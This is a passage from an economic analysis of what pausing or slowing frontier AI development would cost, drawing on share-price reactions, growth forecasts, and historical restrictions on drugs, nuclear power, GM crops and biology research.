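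Some evidence suggests that AI is taking resources from other industries. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building shrank at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter as data centres crowded it out. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, by the economist Dean Baker (2026), describes businesses that can't find construction workers and says that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Computer prices had fallen for decades but are now rising at 13.1 percent a year. Baker is less sure that AI explains the rise in interest rates. If it doesn't, an end to the boom would help home builders less.

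The main problem with Yglesias's argument is that moving resources takes time. A half-built data centre is hard to turn into flats, and a specialist in AI chips may need months to find other work. Companies that borrowed to build data centres have to repay their lenders even if demand disappears. CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, is already under strain. In early November, insuring its debt against default cost a record 12.7 percent of the insured sum per year, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If such companies default, their lenders may also cut back on loans to other businesses. Suppliers counting on Anthropic's purchase commitments would be at risk too. The money already spent on finished data centres, however, is gone whether or not there is a slowdown, and the buildings can still serve customers.

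Shareholders also spend less when they feel poorer. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn uses an estimate that spending changes by 2.7 cents for each dollar change in share wealth. A $3 trillion market loss would then reduce spending by $81 billion, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP. He concludes that growth would slow but stay positive, though a disorderly fall could do more damage by making people uncertain. Economists at the University of Hawaii think the US economy would be growing more slowly without the boom but would not be in recession (UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026)). The consultancy Capital Economics also thinks a pullback probably wouldn't cause a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. It expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, to suffer more (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback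 Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)).

McCluskey's pause would be a much bigger shock than the one Chinn considers. By the same 2.7-cent rule, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $540 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. That is about a year's growth in American consumer spending at the recent rate. Some shareholders live abroad and part of the loss would reverse within a year, so the true effect would probably be smaller. But with inflation at 3.8 percent, the Federal Reserve would have less room than usual to help by cutting interest rates.

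### What share prices did in September and November

Economists often measure the cost of a policy by looking at how share prices move when it is announced. This works best when the announcement is a surprise, the policy is certain to happen and no other important news arrives that day.

Amodei's first pacing essay came out on Saturday, 12 September. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 0.5 percent, Nvidia by 3.4 percent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, by 10.7 percent, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). An index of chip companies was down almost 6 percent that morning, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. An analyst quoted in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explained that if AI progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have. Some software companies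 that compete with AI also gained, including Autodesk, which rose 7.8 percent. McCluskey's model predicts that a pause would cut the value of hyperscalers like Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta by a third. Their rise is some evidence against the model, although the pause he assumes is far harsher than anything Amodei proposed.

Other news that day could explain much of the movement. Oil prices rose and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5 percent. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). OpenAI had also put off selling shares to the public until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank whatever happened to AI research.

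A further problem is that nobody had imposed a slowdown. A share price responds to the change in a policy's probability multiplied by the policy's effect. The index fell by roughly half a percent on Monday, which is what we would expect if a pause would cut it by 27.8 percent and the essay made one about 2 percentage points more likely. But we would expect the same fall if investors became 50 percentage points more confident of a slowdown that would cut the index by only 1 percent.

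The November fall was much larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent and the chip index 12 percent. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and voters had passed most of 41 ballot measures aimed at slowing data-centre construction. But the timing is odd if the election caused the fall. The Dow Jones index rose by 3 percent the day after the election, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*), and the big fall came a day later. AI shares had also been falling since mid-October, as investors worried about borrowing costs and whether AI spending would pay off.

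November is also a poor test because the effects of a slowdown depend on what is limited. Limits on data-centre construction make compute scarcer, so companies that already own data centres could charge more for it. Limits on research free up chips and make compute cheaper. Nvidia might lose sales in both cases, but the first could help cloud companies and hurt their customers, while the second could do the opposite.

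### Why a market loss is not a social loss of the same size

Suppose a chip company sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each costs $10,000 to make. Its annual profit is $20 billion. Then a restriction on AI training reduces sales by 100,000 chips, and weaker demand pushes the price of the other 900,000 down to $22,000. Profit falls to $10.8 billion, so shareholders lose $9.2 billion a year.

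The buyers of the remaining 900,000 chips save $8,000 on each one, or $7.2 billion in all. This part of the shareholders' loss is a transfer to those buyers.

The real loss to society comes from the 100,000 chips that are not made. If each would have been worth $35,000 to its buyer and cost $10,000 to make, society loses $25,000 per chip, or $2.5 billion a year. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit, its shares lose $184 billion in value. At the same multiple, society's loss is $50 billion.

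Share prices can also fall without any change in expected profits, because frightened investors pay less for the same future income. In McCluskey's model, $7.3 trillion of the $20 trillion loss reverses within a year, and more than half of that recovery comes from companies outside AI. If investors had been too optimistic about AI, part of the fall would correct that mistake.

Share prices also exclude some social losses. Like company accounts, they leave out customers' gains beyond the price paid, and they mostly leave out lost wages. A market crash can itself cause defaults and unemployment, and shareholders would bear only part of that damage. The social cost of a slowdown could therefore be larger or smaller than the market loss.

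### What prices can reveal about extinction

Share prices may not fall even if investors think AI might kill everyone. Yglesias points out that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and has some chance of causing extinction, and for most investors the first belief matters more.

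Suppose an index fund would be worth $100 without advanced AI and $200 with it, but AI brings a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The fund's expected value with AI is $180, so its price could rise by 80 percent even if investors fully believed in the danger.

Nobody can make money by betting on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Moving from shares into cash doesn't help, because cash would be equally worthless. The risk might still raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. A saver who saw a 2 percent chance of extinction each year would want roughly 2 percentage points of extra interest. But a boom raises interest rates too. McCluskey expects rates of about 11 percent in 2029 without a pause and 7 percent with one, because growth and the demand for capital would differ. Inflation and government debt also affect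 rates, so a high interest rate alone is very weak evidence of extinction risk.

Share prices are therefore a limited guide to whether a pause is worthwhile. If a pause cut the risk in the example from 10 to 5 percent without affecting AI's benefits, the fund's value would rise from $180 to $190. The extra $10 reflects only the owner's better chance of collecting the money and leaves out the value of staying alive.

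Prices are more informative about disasters that leave survivors. An investor who expects an AI-driven cyberattack to shut down banks for a week can buy options that pay out if bank shares fall, and will still be alive to collect the money.

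## Growth projections: the output and health lost by waiting

A growth forecast covers the whole economy, including wages, whereas share prices reflect only what shareholders expect to gain from AI. Simple arithmetic converts the forecast into a cost of delay.

### From a growth rate to a cost of delay

Suppose the US economy would grow at 2 percent a year without advanced AI and at 4 percent with it. If a restriction makes the faster growth start a year late, the economy grows by 2 percent that year instead of 4, and ends the year about 2 percent smaller than it would have been. After that it grows at 4 percent either way, so it never makes up the difference. For a delay of D years, the share of output lost is

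1 − e^(−(g₁ − g₀)D)

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI and g₁ the rate with it, both continuously compounded. If AI raises growth to 15 percent, a one-year delay leaves output about 12 percent lower for good. With ordinary annual percentages the answer is 11 percent.

D is the delay in AI's benefits, not the length of the restriction. Gould and Bostock expect 60-day waiting periods to delay those benefits by roughly four months. A four-month delay would cost 0.7 percent of output if AI raises growth to 4 percent, and 4.2 percent if it raises growth to 15 percent.

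The loss might also fade. Researchers can keep improving algorithms during a pause and use the results when it ends, and businesses that have learned to work with older models may adopt new ones quickly. But the loss might keep growing if the restriction never ends and AI improves more slowly from then on, as in the years after McCluskey's two-year pause. The table compares these cases, assuming AI would otherwise have raised growth from 2 to 4 percent. In the catch-up case, the gap halves every year. In the last row, the restriction permanently cuts growth from 4 to 3.5 percent.

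| | Output lost after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth starts a year late | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Starts a year late, then output catches up | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Growth stays half a point lower | 0.5% | 4.9% | 13.9% |

The restriction that costs least in its first year costs by far the most in the end.

With GDP at $32 trillion, the catch-up case costs about $1.3 trillion in all. If the 2 percent loss never fades, it starts at about $640 billion a year and grows with the economy. Its present value is about $21 trillion at a discount rate of 7 percent. At 3 percent the sum has no limit, because the yearly loss grows faster than discounting shrinks it. If the deaths of all Americans are valued at the earlier figure of $3,400 trillion, the break-even risk reduction for a $21 trillion cost is about 1 in 160. A year's delay would still be worth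 accepting if it cut the risk of catastrophe by a full percentage point, but not if it cut the risk by a tenth of a point.

Output also catches up if AI raises it by a fixed amount and growth then returns to 2 percent. The total loss is the gain multiplied by one year's output, however gradually the gain arrives. For a gain of 8 percent, the loss is about $2.6 trillion.

### What forecasters expect

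*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts economists who expect AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years with people who think it could push world growth above 30 percent a year. It presents a model called GATE as a way to bridge the two views.

The best-known low estimate came in 2024 from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied four numbers to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them as the share of GDP from tasks AI could affect (20 percent), the share of those tasks for which businesses would find AI profitable (23 percent), the cost reduction where they used it (27 percent), and labour's share of the value of the work (53.5 percent). The product is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten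 years.

That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent into the same formula and got 6.8 percent. Each input is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together, so the result is ten times as large. Both sets of inputs are more than two years old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a newer estimate from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. The paths differ in how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much more productive it makes them. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of those, and productivity on the affected work rises by about 57 percent. In the "extreme" scenario, AI takes part in almost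 half of today's cognitive work and more than doubles productivity there.

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger and GDP 32 percent larger than without AI. If investors were slower to supply capital, the GDP gain could fall to 21 percent. GDP is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 1.6 percent higher in the modest one.

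Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model projects a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects, but it is weak evidence about what will happen.

The model leaves out robotics, so physical tasks hold researchers back and AI does little to speed up growth through research. It also omits some of the feedback through which AI could help automate more work. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound. They also leave out catastrophic risks. The model therefore includes neither the benefits nor the dangers of runaway self-improvement, which would make a delay most expensive and is also the main reason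 people give for wanting one.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. For people to be twice as rich by then, growth would have to average 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year, about the rate Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches in 2030, would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

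Standard growth theory allows such rates, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. But Moll and Imas think these rates depend on five assumptions, all of which must hold. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, instead of on things it can't easily supply, such as land and personal care. Somebody must have the money to buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must also automate research and set off explosive technological progress. Finally, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of what the economy produces. Preventing such attacks is one reason to slow down, so a growth forecast that assumes no disasters overstates what is lost by waiting.

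The argument about spending resembles one by the economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the Anthropic scenarios. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less because the rest of their work did not speed up to match. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of his illustrative calculations, in which replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 percent. It expects changes of this size to take decades.

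That figure is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can substitute the output of one task for another's. When half of all inputs become free, a standard production formula gives 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.2 and 100 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, the value in the Anthropic model. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a broader doubt about models calibrated on the past 40 years. AI may change how people discover new ideas, which would make the old data a poor guide.

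Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that mentions 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, and they would lose that bet under Anthropic's extreme scenario.

| Forecast | US growth with AI, per year | Output lost if it comes a year late |
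|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | under 2.2% | under 0.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 2–3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 22% |

The largest loss in the table is more than a hundred times the smallest. People who expect little from AI have little reason to object to a delay. A delay looks far more harmful to people who expect 30 percent growth, but they usually also expect AI to be powerful enough to be dangerous.

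### Old models and new ones

These estimates all assume that a restriction delays everything AI would do for the economy. But a limit on training leaves existing models in use, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appears small. Anton Korinek told NPR that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, whatever it can do (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026).

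Anthropic researchers estimated that the AI models of the time, with no further improvement, could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if they spread through the whole economy within a decade, as TIME reported. Over ten years, that would make workers about 20 percent more productive. The estimate is probably too high. It relies on time savings estimated from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Korinek and colleagues use gains only about a quarter as large, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. A quarter of the Anthropic estimate would still be a worthwhile gain of a little under half a point a year.

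The Anthropic scenarios model what AI can do separately from how widely people use it, so they allow a rough estimate of how much of the projected productivity gain would remain under a training ban. If AI's reach and its gain per task stayed at their mid-2026 values while use spread as each scenario assumes, wider use alone would deliver about 54 percent of the further gain to 2030 in the modest scenario, 30 percent in the substantial one and 13 percent in the extreme one. The rest depends on models that nobody has trained yet, and that share is larger in the scenarios with larger projected gains.

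These shares are probably too low. The starting value for AI's reach, 14 percent of the economy's tasks, is based on what people already use Claude for and leaves out tasks where use is rare. If today's models could already handle the 30 percent of tasks that the substantial scenario assumes for 2030, the share preserved in that scenario would rise from 30 to about 75 percent. But some businesses may be waiting for more reliable models before they adopt AI, and a training ban would delay them further.

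A ban on frontier training would still let people fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them, reorganise companies to use them and run them more cheaply. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks what the world would lose under such a ban, and says he had not seen a great analysis of the question. The answer surely depends on how long the ban lasts. Firms might need years to make full use of current models, so the first year could cost little. Later years would cost more as firms ran out of new uses for the old models.

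### A trillion dollars for a little progress

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates the value of a boost to progress that raises growth in US income per person from the usual 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year. GDP per person is about $90,000, so the extra growth is worth $90 a year to each American. The gain lasts because later growth builds on a higher base. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, so the extra income adds up to $765 billion across 340 million people.

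Clancy then adds the gains in health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. If progress is 5 percent faster for one year, each person gains 0.005 years of life, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the US health department's range, which makes the 1.8 days worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion for the country. The income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion.

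This simple version ignores discounting, population change and everyone not yet born. Clancy also built a fuller model that includes them, and its default settings give $1.2 trillion too. Clancy's *What is progress worth?* explains that the model calculates, for each year, the cash payments that would leave people as well off as the extra progress would. The value of the progress is the amount a government would have to invest today to fund those payments.

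Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has used the calculation to argue against pausing AI, on the grounds that if slightly faster progress is worth a trillion dollars, slightly slower progress costs about as much. But the calculation leaves out how a pause would change the risk of catastrophe. This report values the loss of every American life at $3,400 trillion. At that value, a pause that slowed progress by 5 percent for a year, at a cost of $1.2 trillion, would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 2,800, or 0.035 percentage points.

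A harsher pause would need a bigger benefit to justify its cost. Stopping all American progress for a year would cost around $24 trillion by the same method, and the break-even would be about 1 in 140. But a limit on AI training wouldn't stop all progress, such as work on batteries and cancer drugs, though that work would perhaps go more slowly than with better AI.

Putting a higher value on life raises the health benefit of faster progress and the loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone by the same factor, so it does not settle whether to slow AI. At $1.5 million per year of life, the top of the health department's range, the health benefit rises from $479 billion to $2.55 trillion.

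### What a year costs in health

We can also compare health directly with the risk of death, without using dollar values. Suppose AI would double the pace of medical progress, raising life expectancy by 0.2 years per year instead of 0.1. If the faster progress starts a year late, the average American loses 0.1 years of life, or about five weeks. Across the population, that is 34 million years of life, worth $9.6 trillion at Clancy's lower figure.

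A catastrophe that killed everyone soon would take about 40 years of life from the average American, so losing 0.1 years is as bad as a 1 in 400 chance of dying in it. If AI would make medical progress ten times as fast, a one-year delay would mean losing 0.9 years of life, and the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 44 to make up for that loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a fuller model of this trade-off.

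These averages don't show how much the losses differ between people. A healthy 20-year-old would lose very little by waiting a year for a new cancer drug, while a patient who dies during that year loses all the benefit it would have given them. The 20-year-old also has more years of life at stake in a catastrophe. Older and sicker people therefore have more reason to want fast progress.

A year's delay in AI might delay treatments by less than a year. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, and AI can't make patients respond any faster. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, an AI that invents more would only lengthen the queue. Better AI would help most where researchers lack ideas or where it can speed up trials. Existing models can also do some of this work during a pause.

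### When slower automation raises welfare

Higher output does not necessarily make everyone richer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher, and cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less. In that scenario, a delay would cost the owners of capital most and leave cognitive workers better off while it lasted.

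Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, go further and argue that slower automation can make society better off overall, even for a government that has no interest in reducing inequality. Suppose automation cuts a bookkeeper's income from $60,000 to $30,000, and she expects to earn $50,000 in five years, once she has retrained and found other work. She would like to borrow in the meantime, but no bank will lend against a job she doesn't have yet, so an extra $1,000 now is worth far more to her than $1,000 plus interest in five years. Her employer, however, compares present and future profits at the market interest rate, so it automates faster than is best for the two of them together. A temporary tax on automation raises her income while she is short of money, but lowers output later.

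Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data on routine jobs since 1980. The model includes unemployment benefits, income taxes and a realistic spread of savings, with about 32 percent of people having almost no savings to draw on. In the model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and 22 years under the best policy. That policy taxes investment in automation at about 5 percent at first, about 7 percent after a decade, and roughly zero by year 25.

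The overall gain is equivalent to a permanent rise in consumption of about 0.20 percent. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Topping up displaced workers' wages would help them just as much, but it would cost the government about $19,000 per worker, or roughly $1.1 trillion in all.

An overall gain of 0.20 percent is modest, and much smaller than the 4 percent in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper of the same title. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *Anthropic的AI效率失灵之忧* (2026), still cites a gain of about 4 percent and presents the study as direct support for Anthropic's view that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier research. AI might make the true gain larger than 0.20 percent, however. The published article reports bigger gains in experiments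 where the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did after 1980.

The study is about how fast firms adopt automation, and it gives little support for limits on training AI models. The tax falls on businesses that install the technology. In the study's economic model, automation gets cheaper over time, and there is no AI research for a government to restrict. A training limit would leave employers free to replace workers with existing AI models. It might even encourage them to, if AI companies moved chips from research to serving customers and those models became cheaper to run. Over a longer period, it would slow some automation, because some jobs need better models than anyone has today.

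The gain Beraja and Zorzi find comes from spreading automation over more years, so that fewer people are short of money at once. A one-year pause followed by automation at full speed would only delay the change. The bookkeeper would earn her old salary for another year and then face the same sudden loss. The extra year would help her cope with that loss only if she used it to save or retrain.

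## Past restrictions on technology: what delay cost and what it prevented

Growth forecasts for AI are guesses, and they vary enormously. But governments have delayed or banned several older technologies, and economists have had decades to study the effects.

### The drugs that never arrived

From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked and to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within about 60 days.

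The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic study of this law in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on demand, then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He predicted 41 a year, and the actual number was 16 (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

Peltzman found little sign that the 25 missing drugs would have been useless to patients. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. He concluded that the law's net effect on patients was as bad as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

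Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between 41 and 16, which is the weak point in his argument. Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries, and better science had made testing more expensive. Doctors and companies had also become more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

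All of these would have affected Britain too, but Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971, which made it a useful comparison. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline would therefore probably have happened anyway. Grabowski and his co-authors estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for a little over a third of the total increase.

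Britain was an imperfect control because it tightened its own safety rules in 1963 and because British companies that wanted American customers had to satisfy the FDA. Both facts make the American law look less costly than it was. The British data also provide a baseline of only two years before 1962.

The requirement to prove that drugs work has remained in force. Patients bore most of the loss it caused, and most could not have known this, because nobody can identify the drugs that companies decided not to develop.

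Thalidomide is a rare case in which the benefit of a delay was easy to see. An FDA reviewer kept asking for more data. The delay worked because other countries were already selling the drug, and doctors there discovered the harm while the US application was still pending. The reviewer was acting under the 1938 law, and *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites drug researchers who believe that the tests required after 1962 would not have kept thalidomide out.

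### One painkiller against 663 drugs

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Approval times had been falling by about 2 percent a year, and then began falling by 9 or 10 percent a year. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun 2007) used sales data for 663 drugs to calculate that getting them sooner was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. A related paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, converts this gain into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

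Philipson and Sun estimated the harm by counting the deaths reported to the FDA for drugs that it approved under the new system and that later left the market. These deaths amounted to about 55,600 lost years of life, worth at most $16.6 billion. They thought this estimate was probably too high, because they had blamed the drug for every reported death and assumed that a slower FDA would have rejected all of these drugs.

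But doctors and patients report only a small fraction of side effects. For the painkiller Vioxx, the reports suggest 1,349 deaths. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. Their results implied that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country, of which 44 percent were fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx took between 630,000 and a million years in total, at least twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

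An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. Even so, the example shows the danger of judging a policy by its usual results. Hundreds of approvals went well, but the harm from one mistake may have offset all their benefits. Heart attacks are so common that tens of thousands of extra ones barely showed up in the official reports.

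Other studies disagree about whether faster approval caused harm. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 before it, but could not establish the cause. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant change in the warnings. A team led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard studied drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Of those 97 drugs, 14 percent had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or the drugs that took that long may have been more doubtful to begin with.

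The best-designed recent evidence is about medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved into a less strict category with similar types that it didn't move. When devices moved from the strictest category to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent, with no significant increase in serious harm. When devices moved from the middle category to the lowest, serious harm fell. Rogers thinks this is partly because manufacturers lost a legal defence against injured patients and became more careful. *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* (Fiedler), which discusses an earlier version of the paper, describes the safety results for devices moved out of the strictest category as mixed and somewhat noisy.

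These were established products such as contact lenses and ventilator tubing. Rogers finds that loosening the rules early, while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the risk. A new frontier model is much more like a device at that early stage than like ventilator tubing.

### Nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut down its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. It never restarted them, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

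Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing roughly the first half of this capacity. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because of deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels.

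An earlier version of the study put the cost at $12.2 billion a year and the extra deaths at 1,100, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published estimate is much lower, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on modelling choices. Electricity customers also paid more, while most producers earned more, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

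The benefit was a lower chance of an accident, which nobody can observe directly but which the history of nuclear power lets us estimate roughly. Suppose a serious accident would cost €400 billion, about twice what the Japanese government estimated for Fukushima in 2016. At €5.5 billion a year, the phase-out breaks even if it prevents one such accident every 73 years. Germany had closed around ten reactors, so each would need a 1 in 730 chance of a serious accident per year. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and four have released large amounts of radiation, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, which is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. The German reactors would have had to be about seven times as dangerous as average for the policy to break even, and they were probably safer than average.

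No such check is possible for a loss of control over AI, because there are no 20,000 years of operation to count.

The American slowdown in nuclear construction is harder to explain. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, when costs were soaring and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 could therefore only have completed a decline that was well under way. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which describes a study by Makarin, Qian and Wang, nevertheless concludes that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

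The study's international comparison is more convincing. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that growth slowed mainly because democracies took longer to finish their plants, and that it slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The delays also kept older reactors running for longer, and these were the most likely to have the accidents people feared.

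Doing without nuclear power can seriously harm public health. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths in 2005, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

### Genetically modified crops

Golden rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but India has never approved it.

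The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. Poor children lost nearly all of those years. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the government would have had to believe the rice did at least $199 million of harm a year to justify waiting.

This is weaker evidence than the drug studies because no country was growing golden rice, so there was nothing to compare India with. Wesseler and Zilberman had to assume how many people would eat it and how much it would help them. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone has argued that regulation was not the main obstacle, since breeders struggled for years to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice. The Philippines approved the crop in 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024.

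The effects of Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops can be estimated by comparison with the Americas, where farmers have grown modified maize and soya since 1996. Most European countries grow none. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent. Much of the gain came from poorer countries with severe pest problems, so European farmers have probably lost far less. Europe also imports modified soya for animal feed, so it gets some of the benefit without growing the crop.

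The same comparison also provides evidence about whether genetically engineered foods are harmful. A 2016 report by the US National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods for twenty years, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no sign of harm to health. Europeans could learn from this without taking the risk themselves, but Europe mostly kept its restrictions.

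### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than feared.

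The cost of the halt fell on a few laboratories and was almost certainly small, since bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. The halt probably prevented little direct harm as well, judging by what researchers found later, but it allowed time to write rules for researching the risks.

The second case lasted longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Researchers with other funding, or in other countries, could continue such work. The government later exempted around half of the roughly twenty affected projects and lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension.

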